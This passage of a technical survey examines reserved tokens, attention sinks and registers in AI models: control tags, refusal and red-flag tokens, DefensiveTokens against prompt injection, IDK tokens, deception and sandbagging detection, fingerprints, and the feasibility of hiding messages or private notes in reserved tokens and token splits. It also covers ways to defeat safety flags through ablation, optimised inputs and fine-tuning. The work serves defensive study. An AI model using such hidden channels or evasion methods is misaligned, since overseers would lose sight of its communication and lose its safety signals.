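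A sink on the first token also cannot store information about later text, because the first token cannot attend to that text. Sinks at later positions can draw on the text before them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports some at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 in a model's written reasoning. They behaved like normal tokens up to layer 22 and then took on a direction similar to the first token's, which suggests they too supply a constant.

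Vision transformers gather information about the whole image at these positions, but they may not use it. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced every register's vector, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information specific to the image being processed. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest DINOv2 model and changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in three smaller ones.

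The classifiers trained on single vectors show that the information is present, and the replacement test shows that the model can classify images without it, so the two results are compatible. With filler dots in language models, by contrast, swapping the contents did change some answers. The replacement test covered only classification, so the registers' contents might still matter for tasks such as estimating depth.

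Other results suggest that the registers' contents are partly redundant. When Baxevanakis and colleagues added register outputs to the vectors that classifiers usually receive, accuracy changed by less than 0.2 points. But *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (2025) found that combining the average register with the class token improved the largest model's accuracy by 1.5% to 2.7% on three sets of unusual images. Registers may hold some information that helps only with unfamiliar input.

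Training can also lead a model to store information in registers. *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a model that reconstructs scenes from several images, uses registers to exchange information between the images. The paper reports that the registers' outputs are useful for other tasks.

The evidence from models that process sound, images and text is weaker. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025) found that 73.5% of sink tokens in such models' answers were words or punctuation with little meaning, yet their vectors resembled the overall input more than other tokens' vectors did. This resemblance does not show that the model uses the information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed the strongest component of the sinks' keys, which lowered scores on two benchmarks. The model evidently needs that component, but it could also need a component that is the same for every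 input and so stores no information about it.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) argues that sinks that look alike can do different jobs, with some suppressing a head's output and others sharing information between positions. This fits the results better than a single explanation, because the well-studied sinks in language models mostly absorb unneeded attention, while those in image models also collect information, whether or not the model later uses it.

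### Safety and robustness

These findings have limited implications for safety. Models can use low-information positions, such as a blank patch or a full stop, for internal computation that no developer assigned to them, so an auditor should not assume that these positions are unused. But the storage found in image models lasts only for one forward pass. It is not evidence of communication or intent, and an attention sink does not by itself give an attacker anything to exploit.

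Sinks make it harder to tell from an attention map what a model relied on, because a position can receive most of the attention while contributing almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues found that adding a register to the image encoder of a vision-language model made the maps clearer without changing the model's average benchmark score of 46.2. In one example, the clearer map showed that the model had attended to the wrong person.

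Jiang and colleagues used these positions to defend CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, which can misclassify an object when someone writes another object's name on it. They located the writing with text-recognition software and moved the long vectors onto those patches, which erased the local information. The attack success rate fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the writing reduced the rate to 7.6%, so the experiment is better evidence of what the neurons do than of a new defence.

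*Robustness Tokens* (2025) added specially trained tokens to DINOv2, which removed most of the effect of images altered to mislead the model. The attacks tested did not take the tokens into account, because the method assumes they stay secret. An attacker who obtained them might do better. *Surgery* (2026) instead uses the sink behaviour of attention heads to limit the damage from harmful fine-tuning.

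Attention sinks can also be used in attacks. *Mirage in the Eyes* used them to make multimodal models describe things that were not in the image. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studied unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, and found that an attacker could build in a trigger that brings the knowledge back. The trigger worked best near the start of the prompt, where sinks usually form. The attacker has to plant this backdoor during training, and the sink only makes it more effective.

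## Tokens set aside for control and for self-report

With register tokens, training determines what the extra positions hold. Developers can also choose a token's meaning themselves. They take a spare token, or add a new row to the model's tables, and place the token in the training examples according to a rule, such as "before every toxic sentence". After training, they can put the token in the prompt to steer what the model writes, or treat the probability the model gives the token as a report on the text so far.

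If $c$ is the token and $x$ is text, control means sampling from $p(x\mid c)$ and self-report means reading $p(c\mid x)$. Both depend on the rule that placed the token in the training data. If a classifier placed it, the token also reflects that classifier's mistakes.

### Tags that steer the text

The model in Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. A toxicity classifier scored every sentence, and software put a "good" tag before sentences that passed a threshold and a "bad" tag before the rest. The model learned tags $c^i$ and sentences $x^i$ as one sequence:

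$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

Korbak and colleagues started generation with the good tag and stopped the model from writing either tag itself (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024). Across 4,096 samples, its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. The tagged model did about as well on language benchmarks, because it had still learned from the bad sentences, but it did worse at writing code.

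The same classifier placed the tags and scored the samples. The result therefore shows that the model learned the classifier's distinction, and human readers might see a smaller improvement.

Tags worked better when they were present from the start of training. In a similar experiment on leaking personal information, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013, while one trained with them only from the halfway point scored 0.0018. Neither model was secure against another language model that searched for prompts to provoke bad output, and the scores were still rising after ten rounds.

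Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why the surrounding text has so much influence. Suppose a model has learned from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, it has to infer the source from the text so far:

$$P(\text{next}\mid\text{text})=P(\text{Wikipedia}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next}\mid\text{text, Wikipedia})+P(\text{Reddit}\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next}\mid\text{text, Reddit})$$

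The model infers how likely each of the two sources is from the text so far, so whoever writes that text can switch the model into another style with a few Reddit-like sentences. A label in the text removes the need for this inference, but it is only one token among many, and later text may outweigh it.

Castillo and colleagues therefore moved the labels out of the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has a second network that reads a list of 844 possible features of the upcoming passage, each marked as present, absent or unspecified. The network that writes the text can read from the second network but cannot change what it computes. The labels steered the model more strongly than prompts or edits to internal activations steered comparable models, and the steering withstood optimised prompts that defeated those methods.

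The separation is incomplete in ordinary use. When no operator sets the features, the model predicts them from the text it has just written, so the text can still influence the channel indirectly. The design also has to be included in pretraining, and the second network is as deep and wide as the first.

### A tag for harmful passages

A tag can also serve for both control and self-report. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text in which a harmfulness tag filled 5% of the positions in passages that a classifier had rated unsafe, and none in safe passages. During generation, a method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations. At each step it checks how likely the tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and picks the most fluent of the rest. Checking every candidate makes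 generation slower.

Overall, the attack success rate fell from 38.8% to 8.4%, measured after the model was trained further on harmless maths problems. Much of this drop came from other changes to the training data. Rewriting unsafe passages in an educational style lowered the rate to 33.6%, adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts on moral reasoning lowered it to 20.0%. The tag and SafeBeam presumably account for the remaining drop of about 12 percentage points.

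Maini and colleagues also tested a model that saw the tag only during instruction tuning. After the same maths training, attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with 8% when the tag had been in the pretraining data. This suggests the association lasts longer if the model learns it early. However, the model that saw the tag late had "standard pretraining", so it may also have lacked the rewritten data, which would exaggerate the benefit of an early tag.

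The best time to start depends on how developers use the tag. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting in the middle of pretraining produced the safest model with ordinary generation, while starting at the beginning produced the safest model with SafeBeam. SafeBeam relies on accurate predictions of the tag, so it probably benefits more from extra training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) replaced the random placement with regular tags and written reflections after each segment.

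A label can be ordinary text instead of a reserved token. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) puts readable descriptions of each document's type, language and source before the text to make pretraining more efficient. The advantage of a reserved token is that developers can keep users from entering it and the model from writing it.

### A token meant to contain bad behaviour

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used a quarantine token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* partly because of that advantage. A model often learns useful and harmful habits together from fine-tuning data. The researchers wanted the model to associate the harmful habits with a special context that it would never encounter in deployment.

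Researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on about 300 million tokens of invented documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a quarantine token is present. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt. When tested without the token, the model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had not been trained on the invented documents. It showed other misaligned behaviour 17% of the time, compared with 41%. Harmless habits in the same fine-tuning data, such as answering in German, still appeared without the token.

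A model that saw the same system prompts but not the documents did not improve, so the documents mattered. That control model also read the token's name as ordinary text, so the experiment does not show that the new token mattered. An ordinary word might have worked just as well with the same documents.

Some of the bad behaviour also returned without the token when prompts resembled the fine-tuning prompts, and the method did not work reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. Telling the model in plain language during fine-tuning that it deliberately gives harmful advice reduced dangerous advice further and needed no new token.

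### Vectors optimised against prompt injection

All these tokens get their meaning from the model's training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, left the model unchanged and trained only the new tokens' vectors. They put five vectors $t$ before the whole input $x$ and adjusted them to make the right answer $y$ more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = -\log p(y\mid [t;x])$$

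Half of the 51,000 training examples contained an injected instruction, and the correct answer was always what the undefended model would have written with no injection present. For a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers each, training optimises about 20,000 numbers, which took an hour on four A100 graphics processors. Developers who don't need the defence can leave the vectors out and use the original model.

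The table gives average attack success rates for four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The reminder is a sentence that repeats the user's task after the untrusted data.

| Test | No defence | Reminder | Five vectors | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 74.6% | 68.4% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| SEP | 79.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| TaskTracker | 27.0% | 11.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
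| InjecAgent (tool use) | 26.6% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, optimised attack | 95.2% | 99.8% | 48.8% | 28.8% |

The five vectors defended against fixed attacks almost as well as fine-tuning the whole model. They also barely reduced quality, since the models' average win rate against a reference model was 29.7% with them and 29.8% without. The last row shows the harder test, in which the attacker knew the vectors and optimised the injected text against them. Almost half of those attacks succeeded, ranging from 25% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74% for Qwen2.5 7B.

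The vectors are unlike any real token's, with entries whose absolute values add up to about 4,330 on average, compared with 34 for tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that no existing tokens could do the same job. But most of the size comes from the random starting values, since the absolute values of 4,096 draws from a standard normal distribution add up to about 3,270. The size does seem to help. Attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time with a single vector that started as the token for a space, compared with 0.5% for one with a random start.

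The vectors' position also matters. Placing five at the end of the input blocked every attack but reduced Llama 3.1's win rate from 29.1% to 5.1%.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reused the method with 20 vectors. The method protects only against instructions hidden in data, because when the user is the attacker, there is no legitimate instruction for the vectors to protect.

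### A token for "I don't know"

A self-report token needs a rule that says when the report is true. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, took the rule from the model's own mistakes, so they needed no labelled data. They added an IDK token and continued training on ordinary text. Wherever the model's first choice for the next token was wrong, they moved part of the target from the correct token to IDK:

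$$\lambda = \tfrac12\left(1-\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L} = -(1-\lambda)\log p_{\text{correct}} - \lambda \log p_{\text{IDK}}$$

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 10% and its top prediction 40%, then $\lambda$ is 0.375, and the model is trained to put 62.5% on the correct token and 37.5% on IDK. The factor ½ ensures that the target for IDK never exceeds the target for the correct token. When the model's top prediction is correct, an extra term, $-\log(1-p_{\text{IDK}})$, penalises any probability it places on IDK.

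Cohen and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way on a billion tokens and compared it with other methods of deciding when to answer. The table gives simple averages over five sets of factual questions.

| Method | Answers given that are correct | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 56.4% | 45.4% |
| Answer only above a confidence threshold | 68.0% | 39.7% |
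| Sample several answers and check that they agree | 73.1% | 44.3% |
| IDK token | 76.4% | 44.6% |

The token did best, but only slightly better than sampling several answers. Sampling needs no training but multiplies the compute used for every question, while the token takes a lot of compute to train once and adds almost none afterwards.

The averages don't show how much the model lost on PopQA. It answered only about a quarter of the questions, and 78.1% of those answers were correct. It got 20.5% of all questions right, down from 35.5% before the training, so it had also withheld many answers that it knew.

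Much of ordinary text is unpredictable because the writer could have chosen another word, and the loss treats this the same as ignorance of a fact. This makes the rule less suitable outside quizzes. The model was likely to produce the token often in longer texts, so Cohen and colleagues ignored the token when they tested summaries. They suggest restricting the training to words such as names, where a wrong prediction more often means the model lacks the knowledge.

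Small models could not learn the token. In the Pythia models with 70 and 160 million parameters, its starting probability was so low that it was rounded to zero. This made the loss very large, and the models' ordinary predictions collapsed.

A successor, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), trains a model to write an "uncertain" marker while reasoning, so that the software can look something up before the model answers. In the paper's comparison, the marker changed the model's later layers more widely than stating a confidence level in words after the answer did.

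### A threshold for refusals

Developers usually set how often a model refuses by changing the number of refusals in its training data, and must retrain it to change the rate. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, replaced this with a threshold. In training, every refusal began with a "refuse" token and every other answer with a "respond" token. In use, the software inserts the refuse token whenever

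$$p(\text{refuse}\mid \text{prompt}) > T$$

and the model continues from there. A lower $T$ makes it refuse more often.

The study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general conversations, about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples, which resemble requests the model should refuse but deserve an answer. Adding refusal tokens raised the F1 score for refusing correctly from 0.918 to 0.940, even without a threshold, and reduced the share of contrast questions wrongly refused from 18.2% to 13.3%.

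The threshold works, but with a single refuse token it applies to every kind of refusal at once. Setting $T$ to 0.1 raised wrong refusals to 22.8%. Jain and colleagues then used a separate token for each of five reasons to refuse, which let them lower the threshold for only two. In those two categories, correct refusals rose from 85% to 90% and from 86% to 94%, while wrong refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

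The token usually matches what the model does next. After a refuse token, the model still answered in 29 of 1,048 cases, often with a disclaimer first. After a respond token, it refused in 46 of 323 cases.

The token's probability is a poorer guide. Jain and colleagues found an average gap (the calibration error) of 0.27 between predicted and actual refusal rates. Halving the scores before converting them to probabilities reduced the gap to 0.23. A developer should therefore choose $T$ by measuring its effects rather than reading a probability of 0.8 as an 80% chance of refusal.

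### A flag that can appear at any point

A refuse token comes before the answer, so it is no help if an attacker gets past the first few words. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three models to raise a flag at any point in a harmful answer. They used one of each model's spare tokens. The loss has three parts:

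$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha_1\sum_{j=k}^{i}\log p(\text{flag}\mid \hat x,\hat y_{<j}) + \alpha_2 D_{\text{after}} + \alpha_3 D_{\text{benign}}$$

The first loss term makes the flag likely at every position of a harmful answer $\hat y$ to a prompt $\hat x$, from position $k$ up to a randomly chosen position $i$. The second measures how far the model's predictions after the flag differ from the original model's, and the third does the same for harmless conversations. The aim is for the model to flag harmful answers without otherwise changing what it writes. The training ran on a single A100.

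The provider's software monitors the flag token's probability and withholds the answer if it passes a threshold, which was 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral 7B. The probability is useful for ranking answers by risk, but thresholds this low show that it is not the model's estimate of the chance that an answer is harmful.

In tests on 159 harmful requests, the flag or a refusal stopped nearly every attack in which the attacker wrote the start of the answer or asked up to 16 times. Each training conversation had only one turn, but the flag worked equally well when the harmful request followed several harmless turns, in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens.

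### How often an alarm is right

These tests contain a far higher share of harmful requests than a real service receives. Xhonneux and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and 1,000 of Jain and colleagues' 1,379 test questions called for a refusal. When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good detector flags can be harmless.

Suppose a flag detects 90% of harmful answers and wrongly marks 5% of harmless ones, and that 1% of all answers are harmful. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful and 90 of those raise the flag. Of the 9,900 harmless ones, 495 raise it too. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct:

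$$\frac{0.90\times 0.01}{0.90\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 15\%$$

The same flag looks very different at other rates of harm.

| Share of answers that are harmful | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

If 1% of answers are harmful, the flag could mark at most 0.9% of harmless answers for half of its alarms to be correct. A test with 159 harmless prompts can barely measure a rate that low, because 0.9% of 159 is only one or two false alarms.

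*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports that a second assessment confirmed the rating of only 2.7% of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated severely harmful. It found 61% to be harmless, including chemical safety sheets, source code and website ownership records. The classifier was separate from any self-report token, but developers use such classifiers to decide where to put harmfulness tags, so the tags can contain the same errors.

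A second check helps if its errors differ from the first's. If an independent detector with the same error rates examined the 585 alarms, it would confirm 81 of the true ones and about 25 of the false ones, so 77% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. Two signals from the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, so the gain would probably be smaller.

### Attacks, new topics and further training

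Attackers could forge control and self-report tokens just as they could forge chat markers. Jain and colleagues point out that a user who could put the respond token at the end of a prompt might stop the model from refusing. Encoding untrusted text separately, which protects chat markers, prevents this too. An attacker would gain little by forging a defensive vector, because its only trained effect is to make the model ignore injected instructions.

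Preventing someone from suppressing a report is harder. Anyone with the weights can ignore the flag or set its probability to zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues don't recommend this defence when users have the weights. They still tested attacks on the model's internals as a worst case. Removing the internal direction linked to refusals defeated the defence in Mistral and Phi-3.5 but not in Llama 3.2. Optimised input vectors also defeated it in Mistral.

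Those input vectors were optimised to make the model start with a compliant answer, not to keep the flag's probability low. An attacker who pursued both goals could probably do better, so these results are weaker evidence of robustness than those from the optimised attacks on DefensiveTokens, where the attacker took the defence into account.

Training a model to refuse questions on a new topic can also make it refuse questions it should answer. Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse only questions about events too recent for it to know. Its refusal rate on ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to about 15%, and a refuse token limited this only when the training data contained few refusals. Adding one answerable question about dated events for each refusal prevented the problem, so these contrast examples mattered more than the token.

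Further fine-tuning can also erase a model's self-reporting. Xhonneux and colleagues assumed that an attacker could fine-tune the model through the provider's interface on about 100 harmful examples. They stored the flag's training in a separate LoRA module and reapplied it after the attack. This restored much of the detection, far more than a module trained to put the flag only at the start of the answer. The method depends on the provider keeping and reapplying the module, so it does not show that the flag itself survives fine-tuning.

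### What the token reports on

Even an accurate token may not tell us anything about the model's internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can correctly call itself a transformer because it was trained to say so, without examining anything inside itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective:

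- It is accurate.
- It would change if the internal state changed.
- The influence is internal, and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- It arises from a representation of the state, and is not just a direct translation of the state into words.

The red flag token is the furthest from meeting these conditions. Its training rule labels the text, so a model could follow the rule by classifying the prompt and answer as any outside reader would. This is not a drawback for blocking harmful answers, but it means that a low flag probability is not evidence of whether the model intends harm.

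The refuse token predicts that the model will refuse, but it also helps cause the refusal, because the model learns in training to refuse after the token. Its predictions are accurate partly because the model follows the token as an instruction.

The IDK token is the most likely to reflect a model's internal knowledge, because the rule used to train it depends on the model's own errors. But a model might learn that obscure names usually lead to errors and produce the token whenever one appears. Researchers could test this with two models that have learned different facts. If each model's IDK token predicted that model's errors better than the other model's errors, the token would reflect more than the general difficulty of the questions.

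*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model needs no special form of self-examination to explain its own activations better than other models can, because it already works in the same internal format.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned models to make choices that followed an unstated preference. With enough training, some models could also describe the preference accurately, although nobody had trained them to. In those models, the parts of the network that mattered for making the choice overlapped more with the parts that mattered for describing it. The same comparison could show whether an IDK token relies on the computation that retrieves a fact or on a separate judgement of the question.

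### Deception, plain words and probes

A token that a model emits when it is being deceptive would be valuable, but it is hard to write a rule for when training should reward it. Developers would need examples in which they know that the model believes one thing and says another. If they instruct the model to lie, it may learn to emit the token in response to the instruction rather than the deception. Ordinary token probabilities are no substitute. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) found that instructions to state falsehoods changed these probabilities in different directions in different models.

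In most recent work on this problem, models report in words. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. When questioned, the models were then more likely to admit to hidden goals in sabotage tasks, which the training had not covered. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe the behaviour it has learned.

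A verbal report can say what the problem is, while a token can only signal a category that developers chose in advance. But verbal reports also produce false alarms. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model wrongly answered yes to 3 of 11 questions about whether it deliberately underperforms on tests. If 1% of models did underperform deliberately and all of them confessed, false alarms at that rate would still leave fewer than 4% of confessions correct. Eleven questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but enough to show that a single yes is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance.

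Detecting harmful text may not require a new token. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) asked models to judge their own unfinished answers and compared the probabilities of the ordinary words "harmful" and "harmless". This comparison separated harmful from harmless answers fairly well, even in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with no training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat markers that open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and read the model's internal values there. Those values distinguished harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the values at the last word of the answer. Much of the information in a red flag is evidently already present in the model, and training the flag makes it readable at every position.

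A small classifier can read a model's internal values directly. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes one that continuously estimates the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of a false statement. The developers adapted it to 29 open models and two common serving programs. The classifier leaves the model's vocabulary and behaviour unchanged, and users have no token to type. On a closed model, only the provider can use it.

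*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that safety models trained to predict a single verdict token rely on superficial cues and are overconfident. A model trained instead to reconstruct the whole text under the assumption that it was safe or unsafe gave better-calibrated results. The criticism of single-token verdicts concerns separate safety models, but refuse and red-flag tokens are trained on a similarly narrow target. A fair test would train a red-flag token and a small classifier on the same examples in the same model, then compare how many harmful answers each catches when both are limited to flagging one in a thousand harmless answers.

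## Whether these tokens can carry hidden messages or triggers

Developers choose what a refuse token or a red flag token means, and their software reads it. The same kinds of token could also carry signals that the people running a model don't know about. One model might output a reserved token that another treats as a message, or someone might train a model to behave differently whenever a rare token appears in a prompt.

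A hidden channel that uses one of these tokens needs a sender that can produce the token, a path that delivers the same token ID, and a receiver that has learned what the token means. An untrained spare token has no such sender or receiver, and much of the software around a model also fails to preserve the token ID.

### How much a token can carry

If the sender chooses among $K$ tokens and uses token $k$ with probability $p_k$, each choice carries at most

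$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k \;\le\; \log_2 K$$

bits. A choice among 256 tokens therefore carries at most 8 bits, and only if the sender uses all of them equally often and the receiver never confuses them. The token's position can carry information too. A single reserved token placed anywhere in a 1,000-token answer can distinguish 256,000 messages, or about 18 bits.

Ordinary words carry less information per token than reserved tokens but attract no attention. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography. In the usual method, sender and receiver run the same language model. The message's bits determine which of the model's likely next tokens the sender picks, and the receiver reruns the model to recover those choices. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) reports between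 about 1 and 4.4 bits per token, depending on the model and on how many candidates the sender could choose from. A 128-bit message would therefore take roughly 30 to 135 ordinary tokens, whereas sixteen reserved tokens could carry it.

The reserved tokens would be much easier to detect. A normal answer contains hardly any, so an operator who logs token IDs can search for unexpected ones with a simple rule. Someone reading the displayed text might not see them, because software often removes special tokens from it. The interfaces that most agents use traditionally returned only text. According to vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, that serving program can now return the exact token IDs of both the prompt and the response on request.

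An ID log can also show differences between sequences of ordinary tokens that look identical on screen. In vLLM's example, a model may write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING" or as "HAV" and "ING". A sender who chose between the two splits could pass one bit without changing the visible text.

### Whether a model would write the token

Training gives very low output scores to tokens that are absent from the training data. If a model's absent tokens had a combined probability of one in a billion at each position (an invented figure), the model would write one about once in every million answers of 1,000 tokens.

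If a model almost never writes a spare token, it would be hard to change that with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs the model has already sampled. The models that learned to reason in 64 reserved tokens first went through a warm-up on training examples that contained those tokens.

Models can produce some other unusual tokens more easily. A fragment or a rare word may be unlikely but still appear occasionally, and a chat model writes its end-of-turn marker in every answer. But the serving software acts on chat markers, so if a model wrote the end-of-turn marker mid-answer to send a message, the software would normally cut the answer off there.

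### What survives conversion to text

Most messages between models travel as text. The sender's software converts tokens to text, and the receiver's tokenizer converts the text back to tokens, which may have different IDs from the originals. In Yan and Murawaki's example, a model generates the tokens " no" and "body", and the receiving tokenizer encodes the text as the single token " nobody".

They generated 1,000 texts at each of several lengths with three models and checked whether any IDs had changed after the round trip.

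| Length in tokens | Llama 2 7B, English | Swallow 7B, Japanese | Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of the tokens were inconsistent, but the chance of a mismatch grows with the length of the text. At 400 tokens, between a third and two thirds of innocent texts contain at least one mismatch, which also limits what an auditor can conclude from an unusual split in an ID log.

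In steganography, a single mismatch can ruin the rest of the message, because the receiver's model then predicts from a different context. Without correction, hidden 128-bit messages failed about 10% of the time with Llama 2, 7% with Qwen2.5 and 5% with Swallow.

Yan and Murawaki eliminated these failures with a filter. Before each choice, the sender's software tests every candidate token by converting the text so far, with that token added, into characters and back. It removes any candidate that would change the token IDs, and the receiver applies the same filter. Every message then arrives intact, provided nobody edits the text. The problematic tokens accounted for only 0.2% to 1.8% of the probability among the 64 most likely candidates.

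An unreachable token could not pass this test, because no text produces it. Spare tokens would not have survived in these experiments either, because the software stripped special tokens when it produced the text. Where software does print them, they survive only if the receiving tokenizer converts their written form back into tokens. Encoding untrusted text separately, the defence against forged chat markers, prevents this conversion.

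*Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) links inconsistent tokenization to tokens that were under-represented in training. Such tokens may contribute, but a mismatch can occur without them, since "no" and "body" are common words.

It is harder for a hidden message to survive edits, whether deliberate or accidental. *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026), which hides messages by controlling the choice of each token, notes that paraphrasing or reformatting can destroy the messages. Ordinary copying and pasting also removes invisible characters. These characters cause false alarms too. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) describes a case in which people mistook unusual space characters for a hidden watermark.

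A watermark is a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It tolerates mismatches better because it spreads one weak signal over the whole text. Correcting the mismatches in Llama 2's output raised one watermark's detection score only from 7.58 to 7.73. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026) avoids the problem by tying the pattern to bytes instead of tokens.

### The path inside one model's own run

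IDs survive much better within a single run. While a model writes an answer, each token it chooses is fed back to it directly as an ID. But when an agent calls a tool, the software often converts the model's output to text, extracts the call and rebuilds the conversation from a list of messages. vLLM lists three ways this can change the IDs: the tokenizer splits a word differently, the software reformats the tool call, or another program applies a slightly different chat template. LMSYS (2026) adds that a message's IDs can depend on which other messages the template processes with it.

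Such changes also disrupt reinforcement learning, because training then adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the model never wrote. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) therefore recommends storing the sampled token IDs and never recreating them from text. This practice also passes every token the model writes to its later turns unchanged, including reserved tokens and oddly split words. A model trained this way could in principle use those tokens and splits as private notes.

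The notes would not always last. Hugging Face points out that long-running coding agents replace old turns with a summary when the context fills up, and that the software for some models deletes the reasoning from every turn except the latest. A helper agent often returns only a summary to the agent that started it. Any code in the original token IDs is then lost unless the summary happens to preserve it.

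### What the receiver would have to learn

A token ID is specific to one vocabulary, so the same number usually refers to a different token in an unrelated model. Two copies of the same model share all their IDs, but they still have no established shared meaning for a token that was absent from their training data.

A model may not be able to tell under-trained or reserved tokens apart. If weight decay has shrunk their input vectors almost to zero, or a developer has reset them all to the same average, they all give the model nearly the same input. The capacity of a channel using 256 such tokens then falls from 8 bits per token towards zero.

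The spare tokens in gpt-oss are a different case, because their input vectors are probably still distinct. A model might be able to learn a code for them from examples in the prompt, as it can for other new symbols. Researchers could test this on the published weights by giving each spare token an arbitrary meaning in the prompt and checking whether the model uses it correctly. In the known working examples, the receiver can respond because of training or because someone edited its vectors or tokenizer.

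### Fingerprints made from rarely used tokens

Developers who release a model's weights may want to recognise copies that others have renamed and deployed. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *UTF*, did this by training a model to give a secret answer to a secret question, both made of tokens that people hardly ever type.

In one fingerprinting method, a model's owner ranks the vocabulary with a version of Land and Bartolo's method for finding under-trained tokens and takes the top 2%. The owner draws 11 to 15 of these tokens for a question and five for an answer, then fine-tunes the model on that single pair. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the question and looks for the exact answer, which requires no access to the weights.

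All four models tested, each with about 7 billion parameters, learned the pair in 6 to 26 minutes. Cai and colleagues then gave each model 500 random sequences of about the same length as the question. The table shows how often these sequences produced the secret answer and compares the method with a version that drew its tokens from the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Secret tokens from the top 2% | Secret tokens from the whole vocabulary |
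|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.6% | 92.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.8% | did not learn the pair |
| AmberChat | 0% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0% | did not learn the pair |

The rarely used tokens made the response more specific. A rate of 5.6% is still high for a secret, since someone guessing at random would see Llama 2's answer after about 18 attempts on average. The high rate matters less for proving ownership, because an unrelated model would almost never produce the same five rare tokens in the right order.

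The results may depend little on under-training in the strict sense, because tokens that are merely rare seem to be enough to produce them. Land and Bartolo confirmed as under-trained only about 3% of the tokens on their shortlist for Llama 2 7B. If the two lists are similar, a question of 13 tokens would contain a confirmed one less than half the time.

The fingerprint also survived ordinary fine-tuning. Llama 2 still gave the secret answer after separate training on maths problems, instructions, conversations and multilingual text. Cai and colleagues report the same for Vicuna and AmberChat but make no such claim for Gemma. Each model had only one secret pair, so a success rate of "100%" means a single test succeeded. Accuracy on two benchmarks, LAMBADA and SciQ, hardly changed, though the fingerprint could still have affected abilities they don't measure.

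The persistence makes sense because, if the new data do not contain the secret tokens, only weight decay changes their input vectors. At the learning rate used here, 0.00002, and an assumed weight decay of 0.1, the vectors would shrink by only 2% in 10,000 steps. The layers that process these vectors do change, so persistence is likely but not guaranteed.

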